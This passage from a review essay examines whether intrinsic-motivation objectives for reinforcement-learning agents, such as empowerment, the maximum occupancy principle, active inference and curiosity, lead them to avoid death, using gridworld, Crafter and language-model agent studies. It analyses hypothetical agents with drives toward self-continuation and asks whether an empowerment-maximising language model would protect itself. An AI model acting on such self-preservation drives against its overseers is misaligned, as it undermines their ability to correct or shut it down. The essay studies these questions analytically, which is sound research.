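The active-inference agent's sum of future penalties stops when it dies, so the researchers also had to assign a single penalty to everything after that point. They used 100. Their model gives being dead a preferred probability of one in a million, which corresponds to a penalty of 13.8 nats per step. Applied at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty would total about 1,382.

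Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that when death carried no penalty, agents with d up to about 2.5 rated a state close to starvation above one with a full store of energy. They describe such an agent as "rewarded for starving". Living usually brings some penalty for ambiguity, since the agent can never see both sources at once, and death ends that penalty. Martin and colleagues proved the same effect for AIXI with negative rewards.

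With the full penalty of 1,382, the agent lived far longer, but it used a much smaller part of the grid and behaved almost deterministically when its energy fell below about 10 to 15. The researchers chose a penalty of 100 because the agent then avoided death and still explored. That is reasonable for studying varied behaviour, but it makes the lifespans of the more erratic agents hard to interpret, because they partly reflect a penalty well below the one the model implies. The size of the penalty hardly affected agents with a high d.

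Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that MOP achieves survival and exploration together, whereas active inference has to trade one for the other. Their evidence is that no value of d matched MOP on both. However, they kept the penalty for death fixed at 100 in this comparison, and varying both d and the penalty might have produced a better active-inference agent. They also describe MOP as having no parameter to tune, but its discount factor affects how much risk the agent takes for immediate variety, though they set it to 0.99 for both objectives.

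### Unequal foresight

The comparisons disadvantage empowerment more than active inference. In both gridworlds, the MOP agent planned with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The free-energy agent looked 200 steps ahead in 2024 and used the same discount factor as MOP in 2026. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead in both gridworlds, and in 2024 it also used the greedy rule. When this agent stays in one room, the experiments do not show whether the cause is its short horizon, its greedy rule or empowerment itself.

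Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a mathematical reason for not treating empowerment like MOP. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, but the information that a sequence of actions carries about a sequence of states can't be added up step by step in this way. This rules out one way of extending empowerment over time, but an agent can still sum the empowerment of the states it expects to visit, as the controllers trained by Zhao and colleagues did. A fairer test would give such an agent the same discount factor as MOP, or limit the MOP agent to five steps. Either would show how much of the difference comes from how far ahead the agents look.

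The measure of success also favours MOP. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues judge the agents mainly by how varied their behaviour is, and MOP is the only one of the three objectives that directly rewards varied actions. Moreno-Bote is an author of all three comparisons and helped to develop MOP. The large difference in the number of trips between food sources is probably still real for these settings. But nobody with a stake in empowerment chose the horizons or the worlds, and researchers with such a stake might have tested the agents in worlds where control matters more than moving around.

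The agent rewarded for staying alive is the most informative comparison for survival in these experiments, and the empowerment agent resembled it on the cart-pole. The hidden-food experiment has no separate survival agent, but the active-inference agent with a high d comes close to being one, and it also stayed by a single food source. Doing little is therefore no evidence that an empowerment agent survives badly.

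### Familiar observations and the dark room

Surprise minimisation takes almost the opposite approach to MOP. *SMiRL* (Berseth and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for keeping its observations familiar. During an episode, the agent fits a probability model to everything it has observed so far, and its reward for the next observation s is ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gives to s. If a square on a game board has been empty 90 per cent of the time, finding it empty again gives a reward of −0.11, and finding it full gives −2.3. The agent also receives the model's current state as an input, so it can learn to create a situation that it can then keep stable.

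Rewarding an agent for keeping its surroundings familiar leads to survival in worlds that become disordered when the agent does nothing. In Tetris, falling pieces fill the board unless the player clears rows, so an agent rewarded for keeping the board looking the same has to play well. Berseth and colleagues report that their agents learned to play Tetris, avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling, without a task reward. They compared the method mainly with objectives that reward novelty, so the results do not show whether it keeps agents alive better than empowerment does.

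The agent avoids death only if dying makes its observations less familiar. If it received the same observation at every step after death, that observation would soon become entirely predictable, and a sufficiently patient agent might accept a brief surprise to reach that state. If the sum of rewards instead ended at death, an early death could also be attractive, because the reward, ln p, is never above zero when observations come from a finite list.

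A long-standing objection to theories in which agents minimise surprise is that such an agent should find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starves. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what the agent's model predicts. An animal whose model predicts food, light and normal blood sugar would find a dark room surprising, and more so as it grew hungrier. This answers the objection for such animals by building their needs into the model, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did when they gave zero energy a very low preferred probability.

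The reply is less useful for SMiRL, whose agent learns what is familiar from its experience in the current episode and has no built-in expectation of being fed. It would have no reason to leave a safe room where nothing happened. Berseth and colleagues restrict their argument to unstable environments, where such rooms are hard to find. Hunger would make a dark room unstable only if the agent could sense its energy, and even then a slow decline might look familiar from one step to the next.

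An empowerment agent would leave a sealed dark room if it could, because its actions there have few effects that it can sense. An MOP agent with β = 0 would have no incentive to leave the dark as long as it could move about freely, but it would leave to look for food once starvation threatened its future actions. The longest-lived active-inference agent of 2026 chose something like a dark room with a food supply, where it stood almost motionless for thousands of steps.

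## The objection that the modeller supplies the survival drive

In the gridworlds just described, an agent whose energy reaches zero can never act again. Somebody wrote that rule, as somebody wrote the frozen bicycle and the deadly lava. This suggests an objection to all the survival results so far:

1. An agent avoids a death only if its model leads to a low score for that death.
2. The score is low because the modeller represented death as a state without options, and decided beforehand which variables belong to the agent and which to its world.
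3. The aversion to death therefore comes from the modeller and not from the objective.

The first two steps are true of every experiment so far in which the agent could die. The third follows only if describing death in a model amounts to telling the agent to avoid it.

### Death as a rise in entropy

Kiefer (2025) develops the objection most fully, against the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). MOP agents avoid death because the experiments model it as a state with zero entropy forever. But Kiefer argues that a real living body must constantly work against dissipation to keep its internal states separate from its surroundings. When it dies, that boundary breaks down and its matter drifts towards thermal equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. An agent that valued only entropy should therefore, other things being equal, find death attractive.

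According to Kiefer, MOP agents escape this conclusion only because they start with a distinction between agent and environment, which he calls a "sense of self". The modeller draws this distinction by sorting the variables into actions and states before the simulation begins. Survival then depends on a constraint that is not part of the objective, namely that an agent with a repertoire of actions continues to exist.

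The argument uses "entropy" more broadly than MOP does. Suppose a living agent has four actions with certain results, and that its remains would move unpredictably among 1,024 arrangements at every step after its death. The dead agent has only one action, doing nothing. With the weight on action entropy (α) set to 1, the most that each objective can award per step, in bits, is:

| | Alive | Dead |
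|---|---|---|
| MOP, actions only (β = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| MOP, actions and resulting states (β = 1) | 2 | 10 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Death is attractive only under the version in the second row. Most of the 2024 experiments used the version in the first row, which does not count the disorder of a corpse. The preprint of Kiefer's paper describes death only as a "much higher-entropy state". The journal version adds "even if it is lower in agent-caused entropy", which is a substantial concession because the first row measures agent-caused entropy.

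Even in the second row, the remains yield reward only if they keep moving unpredictably, as the molecules of a gas do, and the state description records their arrangement. MOP rewards unpredictable change, so a shuffled pack of cards that nobody touches yields nothing, however disordered it is, because its next arrangement is certain. A living body is also full of moving molecules, and a fair count would add their entropy to the middle column. Kiefer's argument therefore shows that MOP with a positive β needs some restriction on whose entropy counts, but not that death would always score higher without one. The cart-pole agents that lingered where their motor was failing, which sometimes made their lives much shorter, are a mild example of the attraction he has in mind.

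### What carries over to empowerment

An empowerment maximiser has no incentive to decay, as the last row of the table shows. The agent's actions make no difference to how its remains scatter, so the empowerment calculation subtracts all 10 bits and leaves zero.

Kiefer sees the difference in much the same way. He describes empowerment as measuring both the variety of outcomes an agent can reach and its control over them. He writes that the constraint he finds hidden in MOP is effectively a version of the controllability constraints that "appear explicitly in active inference and empowerment". He thinks the negative β that brings MOP close to empowerment departs from the spirit of the principle. His argument about entropy therefore doesn't count against empowerment, and to some extent supports it.

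However, his point about the boundary does apply to empowerment. To calculate empowerment, the modeller must first decide which variables are the agent's actions and which are its sensor readings. Suppose someone erases a robot's control program but leaves its motors and sensors working. Empowerment depends on what would happen under each possible motor command, and the erasure does not change that. A robot that scored 2 bits with its program still scores 2 bits without it, although nothing is left to choose a command. To give this death a score of zero, the modeller has to treat the program's decisions as the actions and specify that they no longer reach the motors after the erasure.

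Crushing the robot doesn't raise this difficulty, because it destroys the motors and with them the channel. The claim that a dead agent scores zero therefore holds when death destroys the body, but it depends on the modeller's assumptions when death destroys only whatever was choosing the actions. For an agent that is a program, the second kind of death is at least as important as the first.

### Bodies that have to be maintained

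Critics from enactive cognitive science raise a related doubt about whose goals an artificial agent pursues. In their view, living things give meaning to the world by keeping themselves in existence. Froese and Ziemke argued in 2009 that robots lack this because a designer can set their values from outside. They proposed that an agent with purposes of its own must generate its own identity, as a cell does by continually rebuilding itself, and must regulate its interactions with the world in relation to the limits of its viability. Both requirements draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that an organism, unlike an artefact, must keep acting to continue existing.

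*Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (Guckelsberger and Salge, 2016) argues that empowerment can meet these requirements if the agent's existence is already precarious. Maximising empowerment then gives the agent a way to maintain its existence, but it cannot make that existence precarious, so the designer or the environment has to supply a body that can fail. The paper does not address whether the requirements are enough for genuine purposes.

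Guckelsberger and Salge reason that such a body needs energy and materials, which the agent can obtain only by sensing and acting. An agent with zero empowerment can do neither effectively, so its body will eventually fall apart. They conclude that zero empowerment marks the limit of viability, and that "there is no need to explicitly define a death state". They also argue that an agent that protects its empowerment protects its ability to keep doing so, and they compare this loop to the way a living system keeps its own organisation constant.

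They argue that an energy gauge would not be an adequate substitute, because someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full. Empowerment also gives warning before anything has gone wrong. For example, on a narrow bridge in a high wind, an agent that can only be intact or destroyed can still rate the edge as worse than the middle, since a gust there is more likely to end its ability to act.

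The inference from zero empowerment to decay works for an animal that feeds itself, but not for a prisoner whom guards feed or an ordinary robot, which can spend a year in a cupboard and start up again. Guckelsberger and Salge recognise the robot case, noting that most present robots do not depend on constant self-repair. They count an agent as dead when it cannot recover by its own efforts, and distinguish this from the complete loss of its organisation, which no outside help could reverse. Robots that do not need constant self-repair fail to meet Jonas's condition, and their influence is much more loosely linked to their continued existence than an organism's is.

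The evidence cited for the claim that empowerment keeps agents away from their limits is the 2014 simulation with the shared food store, where agents survived under serious scarcity. But some agents in that study were indifferent between eating and starving, and looking further ahead made this worse. An agent that regulates itself according to its viability ought to eat most reliably when food is short.

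Guckelsberger and Salge also claim more in their conclusion than in their discussion. In the conclusion, they describe empowerment-driven agents as autopoietic, or self-producing. In the discussion, they accept that they have assumed a boundary between agent and world, and that they have not shown that an agent emerging without a designer's direct influence would maintain one. A self-producing agent must produce that boundary itself, so the objection stands on this point.

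### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Kiefer and Polani, propose two conditions of physical embodiment in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), also titled *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. Both conditions are named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Under "being-in-the-world", an agent's sensors, actuators and decision-making are part of the environment, so events can damage or change them. Under "being-towards-death", the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it spends energy to resist.

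From these conditions they derive first self-maintenance and then care. An agent that drifts towards death has to act against the drift, which gives it a homeostatic drive. It can best meet its future needs by gaining control over whatever affects them, which gives it a drive towards empowerment. Since no individual lasts for ever, helping others to persist can extend the agent's own striving beyond its death. Care would then follow from the agent's situation without anyone having to add it as a goal.

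The first step is too quick, because an agent can need something without wanting it. A robot that will rust unless it oils itself does not thereby acquire a tendency to oil itself. Natural selection can produce such tendencies, because organisms without them leave fewer descendants, and Christov-Moore and colleagues cite biological evolution as their evidence. That supports the claim for a population that reproduces and competes over many generations, but an engineer who builds one vulnerable robot still has to give it an objective.

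The second step rests on the claim that more empowerment corresponds, "in expectation", to a greater ability to avoid terminal states. The paper offers no proof of this, and the flooding room is a counterexample for any horizon too short to include the flood. The third step is the most speculative. The paper itself notes that an agent can also increase its empowerment by forcing another to serve it, which is a reason to doubt this step.

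Christov-Moore and colleagues did not test their ideas. Their paper proposes a research programme, with simulations to follow. Its main claims are that robust prosocial behaviour can emerge from embodiment alone, and that maximising empowerment over several timescales can lead to care for others. The paper lists both as questions for future work, so they are still hypotheses.

The nearest experiments point the other way. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their own energy near a set level. In the simplest world, one agent has food and its partner has none. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes the food across, and an agent that is not fed has a 10 per cent chance of dropping from high to low energy. If either stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends. The researchers compared four versions of the agent with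 the food, running each 20 times:

| What the agent with the food receives | Does it keep its partner fed? |
|---|---|
| Only its own energy state | No |
| A view of its partner's energy state | No |
| Its partner's need added to its own, at half weight | Yes, by passing food very often |
| Both the view and the added need | Yes, mainly when the partner is low |

Seeing the partner's hunger made no difference until the researchers built that hunger into the agent's own drive. Yoshida and Man report the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, both agents risk accidents that leave them unable to move until the other feeds them, so they share the kind of vulnerability that is supposed to produce care. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier preprint of this work, concludes that prosocial behaviour requires some motivation beyond each individual's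 own homeostasis. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite that preprint in support of an overlap between one's own interests and those of others, but in these simulations the researchers built in that overlap.

These agents, however, were rewarded for homeostasis, not empowerment. In the food-sharing world, the agent with the food could keep its energy high by eating at every step. Its partner's starvation ended the episode, but a reward based on changes in the agent's own hunger gave it no incentive to prolong the episode. An empowerment maximiser might have fed its partner if it foresaw that the partner's death would end its own influence. It would have done so to preserve that influence rather than out of care, and only while its influence depended on the partner's survival.

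### Is a fact about the world a disguised reward?

The obvious reply to the objection is that every model has to encode physics. A robot at the bottom of the sea with flooded motors cannot move, whatever commands it receives, so a model that leaves this out is wrong. By contrast, two designers can give different rewards for reaching a door, say 10 points and 50, without either making a factual mistake.

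An agent with the same model but the reverse objective, seeking the lowest empowerment it can find, would seek death instead of avoiding it. The model's entry for death therefore does not determine whether the agent seeks or avoids death, and the third step of the objection fails in its strongest form. An aversion to death needs both the description of death and an objective that ranks such states low.

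Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, defend MOP along similar lines. They treat terminal states, which include severe dehydration and devastating fractures as well as death, as limits that the body sets on behaviour. They deny that a terminal state is equivalent to an infinitely negative reward. Such a reward, they argue, would produce a deterministic agent that stays as far from danger as possible, while a MOP agent keeps varying its behaviour among safe paths.

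The two agents differ, but less sharply than this suggests. Like the free-energy agents that preferred all living states equally, an agent facing an infinite penalty has no reason to keep its distance from death if the results of its actions are certain. And MOP's policy does not exclude fatal actions altogether, as Moreno-Bote and colleagues imply, but only makes them unlikely. The stronger defence is that a designer who writes down "a corpse has no choices" is stating a fact rather than expressing a wish.

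This defence covers only what physics determines. The modeller still has to choose how finely to describe a wreck, and that choice alone could change a falling car's score from 3 bits to zero. Two further cases show what else a modeller can decide, knowingly or not.

### A worn joint and a restored copy

A hypothetical legged robot can stay on smooth ground, where it can reach any of 8 places at each step, or on rough ground, where it can reach any of 16. Each step on rough ground wears a joint, and after 200 such steps the robot breaks down permanently. It can return to smooth ground at any time before then.

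If the agent's model includes the wear, a one-step horizon is enough to save it. Rough ground scores 4 bits and smooth ground 3, so the agent stays on the rough ground until the joint has almost worn out. Any further step there would then lead to a score at or near zero, so it walks back to the smooth ground. If the model leaves out the wear, rough ground still scores 4 bits at step 199, and would over any horizon, so the agent stays there and breaks down. The robot has the same body and objective in both cases, so whether it survives depends on whether the modeller included the wear.

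The omission is a factual error that anyone could correct by inspecting the joint, so the case supports the objection less than it seems to. An agent explicitly instructed to survive would be in just as much danger, because it would have no reason to avoid the rough ground either. The case does show that an empowerment maximiser won't protect its body simply because it has one, since it protects the body as its model describes it.

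Animals rarely have to learn for themselves that movement can wear out their bodies. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that an animal with a drive towards varied movement would tend to jerk its limbs about at random and damage its joints and ligaments. They suggest that muscle pain and fatigue may have evolved as warnings against such damage. For robots, Christov-Moore and colleagues recommend simulations in which motors weaken and sensors lose precision as damage accumulates. Such gradual wear could lower empowerment long before the final failure, so an agent that modelled it would have an earlier reason to leave the rough ground. But the warning would still come from the designer, as it came from evolution in animals, and not from the objective.

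The second case involves no error. A robot works in a building with eight rooms, and every midnight its operators save a copy of its program and memory. If something destroys the robot at noon, they will load the copy into an identical replacement at midnight, in a building with sixteen rooms. The agent's model represents all of this correctly. Suppose the agent takes one action an hour, looks 24 hours ahead, and can get from any room to any other in its building within 12 hours.

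One modeller defines the agent as this particular machine. Destruction is then an absorbing state with an empowerment of zero, while staying intact is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the agent protects itself. Another modeller defines the agent as the program, in whichever machine it runs. If the machine is destroyed at noon, the next twelve commands have no effect, but the twelve after that can take the replacement to any of sixteen rooms. That is worth 4 bits, so this agent chooses destruction. It would lose its memories of the morning, but that lowers its score only if it reduces what the agent can do later.

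With a six-hour horizon, both agents score destruction at zero and avoid it. Guckelsberger and Salge's remark that nobody can turn off a robot without its empowerment dropping to zero also depends on the horizon. It is true over any horizon shorter than the time the robot will spend switched off, but over a longer one, an agent that expects someone to switch it on again keeps some empowerment.

The two modellers agree about every physical event, so inspecting the robot could not show that either is wrong. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state as one that leaves "no possibility of continuation for an agent", so whether the noon destruction is terminal depends on whether the copy counts as the same agent. A designer who cares about the hardware can treat the copy as a different agent, which makes the destruction terminal, while one who considers the hardware expendable can treat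 the copy as the same agent. In this case, the choice of encoding has the effect that a reward for staying intact would otherwise have.

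## Evidence from large learning systems and from people

The agents in the lava and food worlds had access to the rules, so they could simulate the results of each action. An agent that receives only the pixels of a video game has to learn what its actions do, and it can only estimate its empowerment. Researchers have run reward-free agents in dozens of such worlds but rarely measured how long the agents stayed alive. Most studies measured task success, such as a game score, or variety, such as the number of different situations an agent reached. Neither measures survival, because an agent that hides in a corner may outlive one that scores highly or one that explores the whole map.

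### A bound that a network can learn

The usual definition of empowerment starts from the uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts what remains once the action is known. Because mutual information is symmetric, Aubret and colleagues can instead write empowerment as the uncertainty about the agent's actions minus what remains once the outcome is known. This form suits neural networks because guessing which of a few actions the agent took is an ordinary classification problem, whereas assigning a probability to every possible next image is very hard.

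Much recent work also replaces fixed action sequences with skills. A skill is a way of behaving that the agent selects by a label z, and it can respond to events along the way. Suppose the agent picks a label with probability p(z), carries out the skill from state s and later finds itself in state s₊. A network q sees both states and guesses the label. Whatever the network guesses,

I(Z; S₊ | s) ≥ average of log₂ [ q(z | s, s₊) / p(z) ]

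The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. It equals the true mutual information only when q gives every label its correct probability, and it falls further below as q's estimates get worse. If an agent has eight equally likely skills, each of which takes it to a different room, the mutual information is 3 bits. A network that gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 yields a bound of 2.85 bits. An untrained network that gives each skill a probability of 1/8 yields 0 bits, and one that gives the correct skill a probability of 0.01 yields −3.6 bits.

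Skill-discovery methods use this bound as a reward. They train the skills to produce outcomes that the network can tell apart, and they train the network to recognise those outcomes. *Scaling Empowered Agents* distinguishes skill discovery from maximising empowerment. Skill discovery makes the agent versatile from wherever it starts, while an empowerment maximiser moves to states from which many skills work. The paper's agent therefore has two policies. One learns the skills, and the other receives the estimated empowerment of each state, in bits, as its reward. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy and then tries a skill from the state it reaches.

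Skills can respond to events, so they also avoid the problem of the tightrope walker who had to commit to ten leans in advance. *Scaling Empowered Agents* also changes the horizon by measuring the outcome at a random future time, with later times less likely according to a discount factor γ. The room that floods after ten steps then scores about 3(1 − γ¹⁰) bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the safe corridor. At γ = 0.9 the room scores 1.95 bits, so the agent chooses it and drowns, but at γ = 0.99 the room scores only 0.29 bits and the agent takes the corridor.

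### How an estimate can lose the aversion to death

Skill discovery on its own gives an agent no reason to avoid dying. Eight skills that drive the car off the cliff road and land it in eight different positions are perfectly distinguishable, so they earn as much reward as eight skills that drive to eight different towns. Even if all deaths look the same, an agent with eight skills can use one of them for dying, because death is easy to distinguish from the other seven outcomes.

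An agent that moves towards high empowerment should do better, but only if its estimates rank the states correctly. The bound cannot overrate a permanent, featureless death. Every skill leads to the same state, so the network can do no better than give each skill its prior probability, which yields an estimate of zero. Any other guesses yield less. However, the bound can underrate safe places. Suppose an agent has practised for a long time in a canyon that will flood and has hardly ever been on the high ground above it. The network can identify the agent's skills in the canyon but not on the high ground, so the canyon scores higher even if the agent could do more above. If poor guesses push the estimate for the high ground below zero, drowning, with an estimate of zero, also scores higher than the high ground.

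Better guesses do not remove all the error, because the agent may not yet have learned the skills that a state allows. Researchers call the information that the agent's present skills carry *effective* empowerment, and the most that any set of skills could carry *potential* empowerment. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn that estimates based on an agent's current policy "can be a very weak bound in practice". For example, a robot that has not learned to swim would underrate a lake, which is useful, but if it has not learned to climb either, it would also underrate the ladder out of the lake.

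The number of skills also limits the score. With eight skills, no state can exceed 3 bits, so a place with eight options gets the same score as one with eight hundred. In smooth, noiseless worlds, paths count as distinct however close they are. Jung and colleagues had this problem with the pendulum, and Garg and colleagues have it too. Both groups respond by adding noise, which Garg and colleagues add to the actions.

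Garg and colleagues estimate potential empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour, without letting the agent act. They then use the estimate to direct exploration in goal-reaching tasks, so they measure task success, not survival. Recordings could help an agent survive, because it cannot learn from its own death but could learn that a cliff is deadly from a recording of another agent's fall. None of these studies has tested this.

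### Curious agents and the end of the game

The largest early experiment without task rewards used curiosity instead of empowerment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and several simulated robots and mazes. A network predicted a compressed description of the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and the agent's reward was the squared prediction error. As the network improved, familiar places gave less reward.

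Game simulators normally send a signal when a game ends, and a standard learning algorithm then stops adding up rewards. Burda and colleagues realised that an agent can learn to survive from this signal, whatever its objective. Suppose a curious agent receives a reward of 0.1 per step and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Staying alive is worth about 10, while dying is worth zero because the sum stops. But an agent that received a meaningless constant reward of 0.1 would have the same reason to stay alive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for an agent to get a high score. Rewards that are always negative would have the opposite effect, as they do for AIXI.

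They therefore removed the signal. The sum of rewards then continued into the next game, so death became just another event, which returned the agent to the start. If the next game is worth 8 in the example, the agent loses 2 by dying instead of 10. If the next game were worth 12, the agent would do best to die.

The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned them to the opening of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. In Breakout, a lost game resets the bricks to a familiar pattern, while a long game produces increasingly unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that curiosity can keep an agent alive without a hidden survival reward. However, the effect depends on the opening being predictable, and the paper has no matching run with the signal restored to show how much the signal would have improved survival.

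The main measure was task success. Curious agents that used one kind of learned image description collected more points than random players in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and those that used a fixed random network did so in 70 per cent. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. In Super Mario Bros. the agents discovered 11 levels. Episode length gives some evidence about survival, which can differ from success. In Pong, games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent had learned to keep the ball in play instead of winning points.

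Skills learned on one Mario level helped on another with the same daytime colours. On a level with night colours the benefit was smaller, and it disappeared for agents that used the random description. A television that changed channel at random whenever the agent pressed a button greatly slowed agents looking for the exit of a maze, because they could never learn to predict the next channel. Empowerment should be less affected by this problem, because it subtracts outcomes that the agent cannot control. The button lets the agent choose only between changing the picture and leaving it, and that choice is worth at most 1 bit however many channels there are.

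The end-of-game signal matters for learned empowerment too. If death is permanent, ending the sum of exact empowerment at death changes nothing, because a dead agent would add zero anyway. In a game that restarts, the choice resembles the one about the robot with the saved copy. Ending the sum at death treats the next life as another agent's. If the sum continues, death returns the agent to the start, so an agent in a poor position would have a reason to die if the start offered more options. A report that an agent "learned to survive" in such a game means little unless it states whether the sum ended at death.

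### Scoring behaviour afterwards

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded agents that pursued other aims and calculated how highly each objective would have scored them. This avoided training a separate agent for every objective, which takes a lot of computation. They used three Atari games and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft. Seven agents played each Atari game for 100 million frames and five played Minecraft for 12 million, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs and 2.1 billion steps. The agents included random players, agents that did nothing, agents that learned from the game's score, and curious agents with and without access to that score.

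To make counting manageable, the researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels. They measured human similarity as the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. Input entropy measures how varied the agent's images were, and information gain measures how much the agent could have learned about the game's rules. The table gives the correlations across the 26 pairs.

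| | With human similarity | With task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | – |

Empowerment had the weakest link to both measures. This may be partly because Matusch and colleagues measured how much information an agent's actual actions carried about the next image, and did not maximise over what the agent could have done. The agent that did nothing therefore had zero empowerment in every game, although it could have moved at any time. In Breakout, the random player had the highest empowerment because almost any action moves the paddle. But it earned less than an eighth as many points as any learning agent. Points come from returning the ball, so it presumably lost lives quickly.

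Human similarity measures variety, because it records which situations an agent reached, not what it did there or how long it lasted. An agent that never gets past the opening of a game has little chance of seeing what human players saw, which helps to explain why input entropy ranked highest. The study has no separate measure of survival. It also does not show what an agent trained to maximise any of these scores would do, since a quantity that correlates with good play in recordings can produce different behaviour when an agent pursues it.

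### Skills on a common benchmark

*URLB* *(2021)* introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which lets agents practise without a task reward and then measures how well they adapt to a task. It sorts objectives into three families: knowledge-based methods reward prediction error, as Burda and colleagues did; data-based methods reward varied states; and competence-based methods, the most closely related to empowerment, reward distinguishable skills. *URLB* tested eight algorithms on 12 simulated robotics tasks, with ten repetitions and two kinds of input, in about 8,000 runs.

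Competence-based methods did much worse than the other two families, which performed about equally well. *URLB* suggests that the methods of the time could handle too few skills for the range of movement these robots allow, and that a more powerful network for recognising skills would help.

Later results support that suggestion. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports that a skill-based method averaged 77 per cent across the benchmark's 12 tasks, counting only the middle half of the runs, and clearly beat the pure exploration methods. The method also rewards exploration within each skill, so the gain can't be credited to distinguishable skills alone. The boundaries between the families are also loose. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) moves one leading method, CIC, from the skill family to the data-based one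 because CIC performed best when its reward came only from varied states.

These scores measure task success after further training. Episodes on the benchmark have a fixed length, so a robot that falls and lies on its back for a while loses only time. An agent can therefore score highly whether or not it would avoid permanent failure.

### Empowerment in Crafter

Crafter, the game with hunger, thirst and enemies, is a better test of survival behaviour. The enemies attack at night, and when the player's health runs out, the game restarts in a new world with an empty inventory. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports that its empowerment maximisers built houses at night early in training and learned to make and use tools. Each observation in this version of the game consists of 1,345 numbers, far too many for a table of states.

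The house is similar to the shelters that agents dug against lava in 2014, but those agents had a perfect model of their world, while these had to learn what shelter does. The researchers measured empowerment only over the inventory, so a wall has no value in itself but could raise the score by keeping the agent alive to collect and craft. A more mundane explanation is that placing a block also changes the inventory, so an agent that merely exercised that control would leave walls behind. Building at night, when the enemies come, fits protection better, but a count of deaths with and without the houses would be stronger evidence. The reported result concerns the variety of behaviour that appeared.

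In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 24 adults and 26 children play a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. They compared the players with two kinds of reward-free agent, one seeking novelty and one seeking varied states, and with agents rewarded for achievements and health. They trained 13 copies of each kind of agent for a million steps.

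Adults explored better than the reward-free agents on every measure, and the agents needed over 100 times as many steps to reach similar results. The agents with designed rewards came close to adults in average achievements per game. People who achieved more also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain.

The method of calculating empowerment probably explains some of its link with achievements. Lidayan and colleagues computed one-step empowerment from the effects each player had already seen and summed it over all states. States a player had not explored added almost nothing, so the total tends to rise as someone plays, whatever their motive. The total also covers the inventory, and many achievements involve collecting or making something, so the same events raise both figures. None of the agents in the study maximised empowerment.

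The study measured exploration, and its players were not especially careful to stay alive in the game. Each played between 5 and 28 games in a session of at most 20 minutes. One child suggested that they should "figure out what happens when i die", which is a sensible experiment when the game restarts.

*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that maximises control over its surroundings may become specialised to them, so its behaviour may not carry over to another environment. The paper's example is an agent that builds a wooden fortress suited to a forest and then has to live in a desert. The paper proposes measuring empowerment over the agent's own store of knowledge instead, by how many different and predictable ways the agent can revise what it knows. It reports no experiments. The proposed measure would also weaken the link with survival, because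 an injury that leaves the agent's knowledge intact need not lower the score.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads text and acts by writing commands, so the same situation can be described to it in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method for this setting called EELMA. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", get similar lists. Two networks then learn to score possible later situations, one from the present situation alone and the other from the present situation and the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action influenced what came later.

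The method estimates effective empowerment, averaged over the situations an agent meets. An agent that always made the same move in a given situation would score zero, however good the move was. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals to produce varied behaviour. Each network's training objective gives a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds need not be a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

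Song and colleagues checked their empowerment estimates in two games small enough for an exact calculation: moving around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, and the four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The estimates were lowest for an agent walled in by fixed boxes and highest for one that could push the boxes. They also report that agents with higher empowerment achieved more on average, both in these games and in tests of web browsing and tool use.

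Empowerment has been proposed as a measure of general ability that needs no list of goals. Some theory supports this, since an agent with more influence can expect to collect more rewards if they are scattered evenly over all situations. But nobody trained the tested agents to increase their empowerment, so the results concern task success and don't show whether an empowerment-maximising language model would protect itself.

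*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the human user's empowerment, rather than the agent's own, as a training signal for language models. An agent trained this way learns to leave the user with more influence, and its continued operation matters to the objective only as far as it helps increase that influence.

### What people try in a creative game

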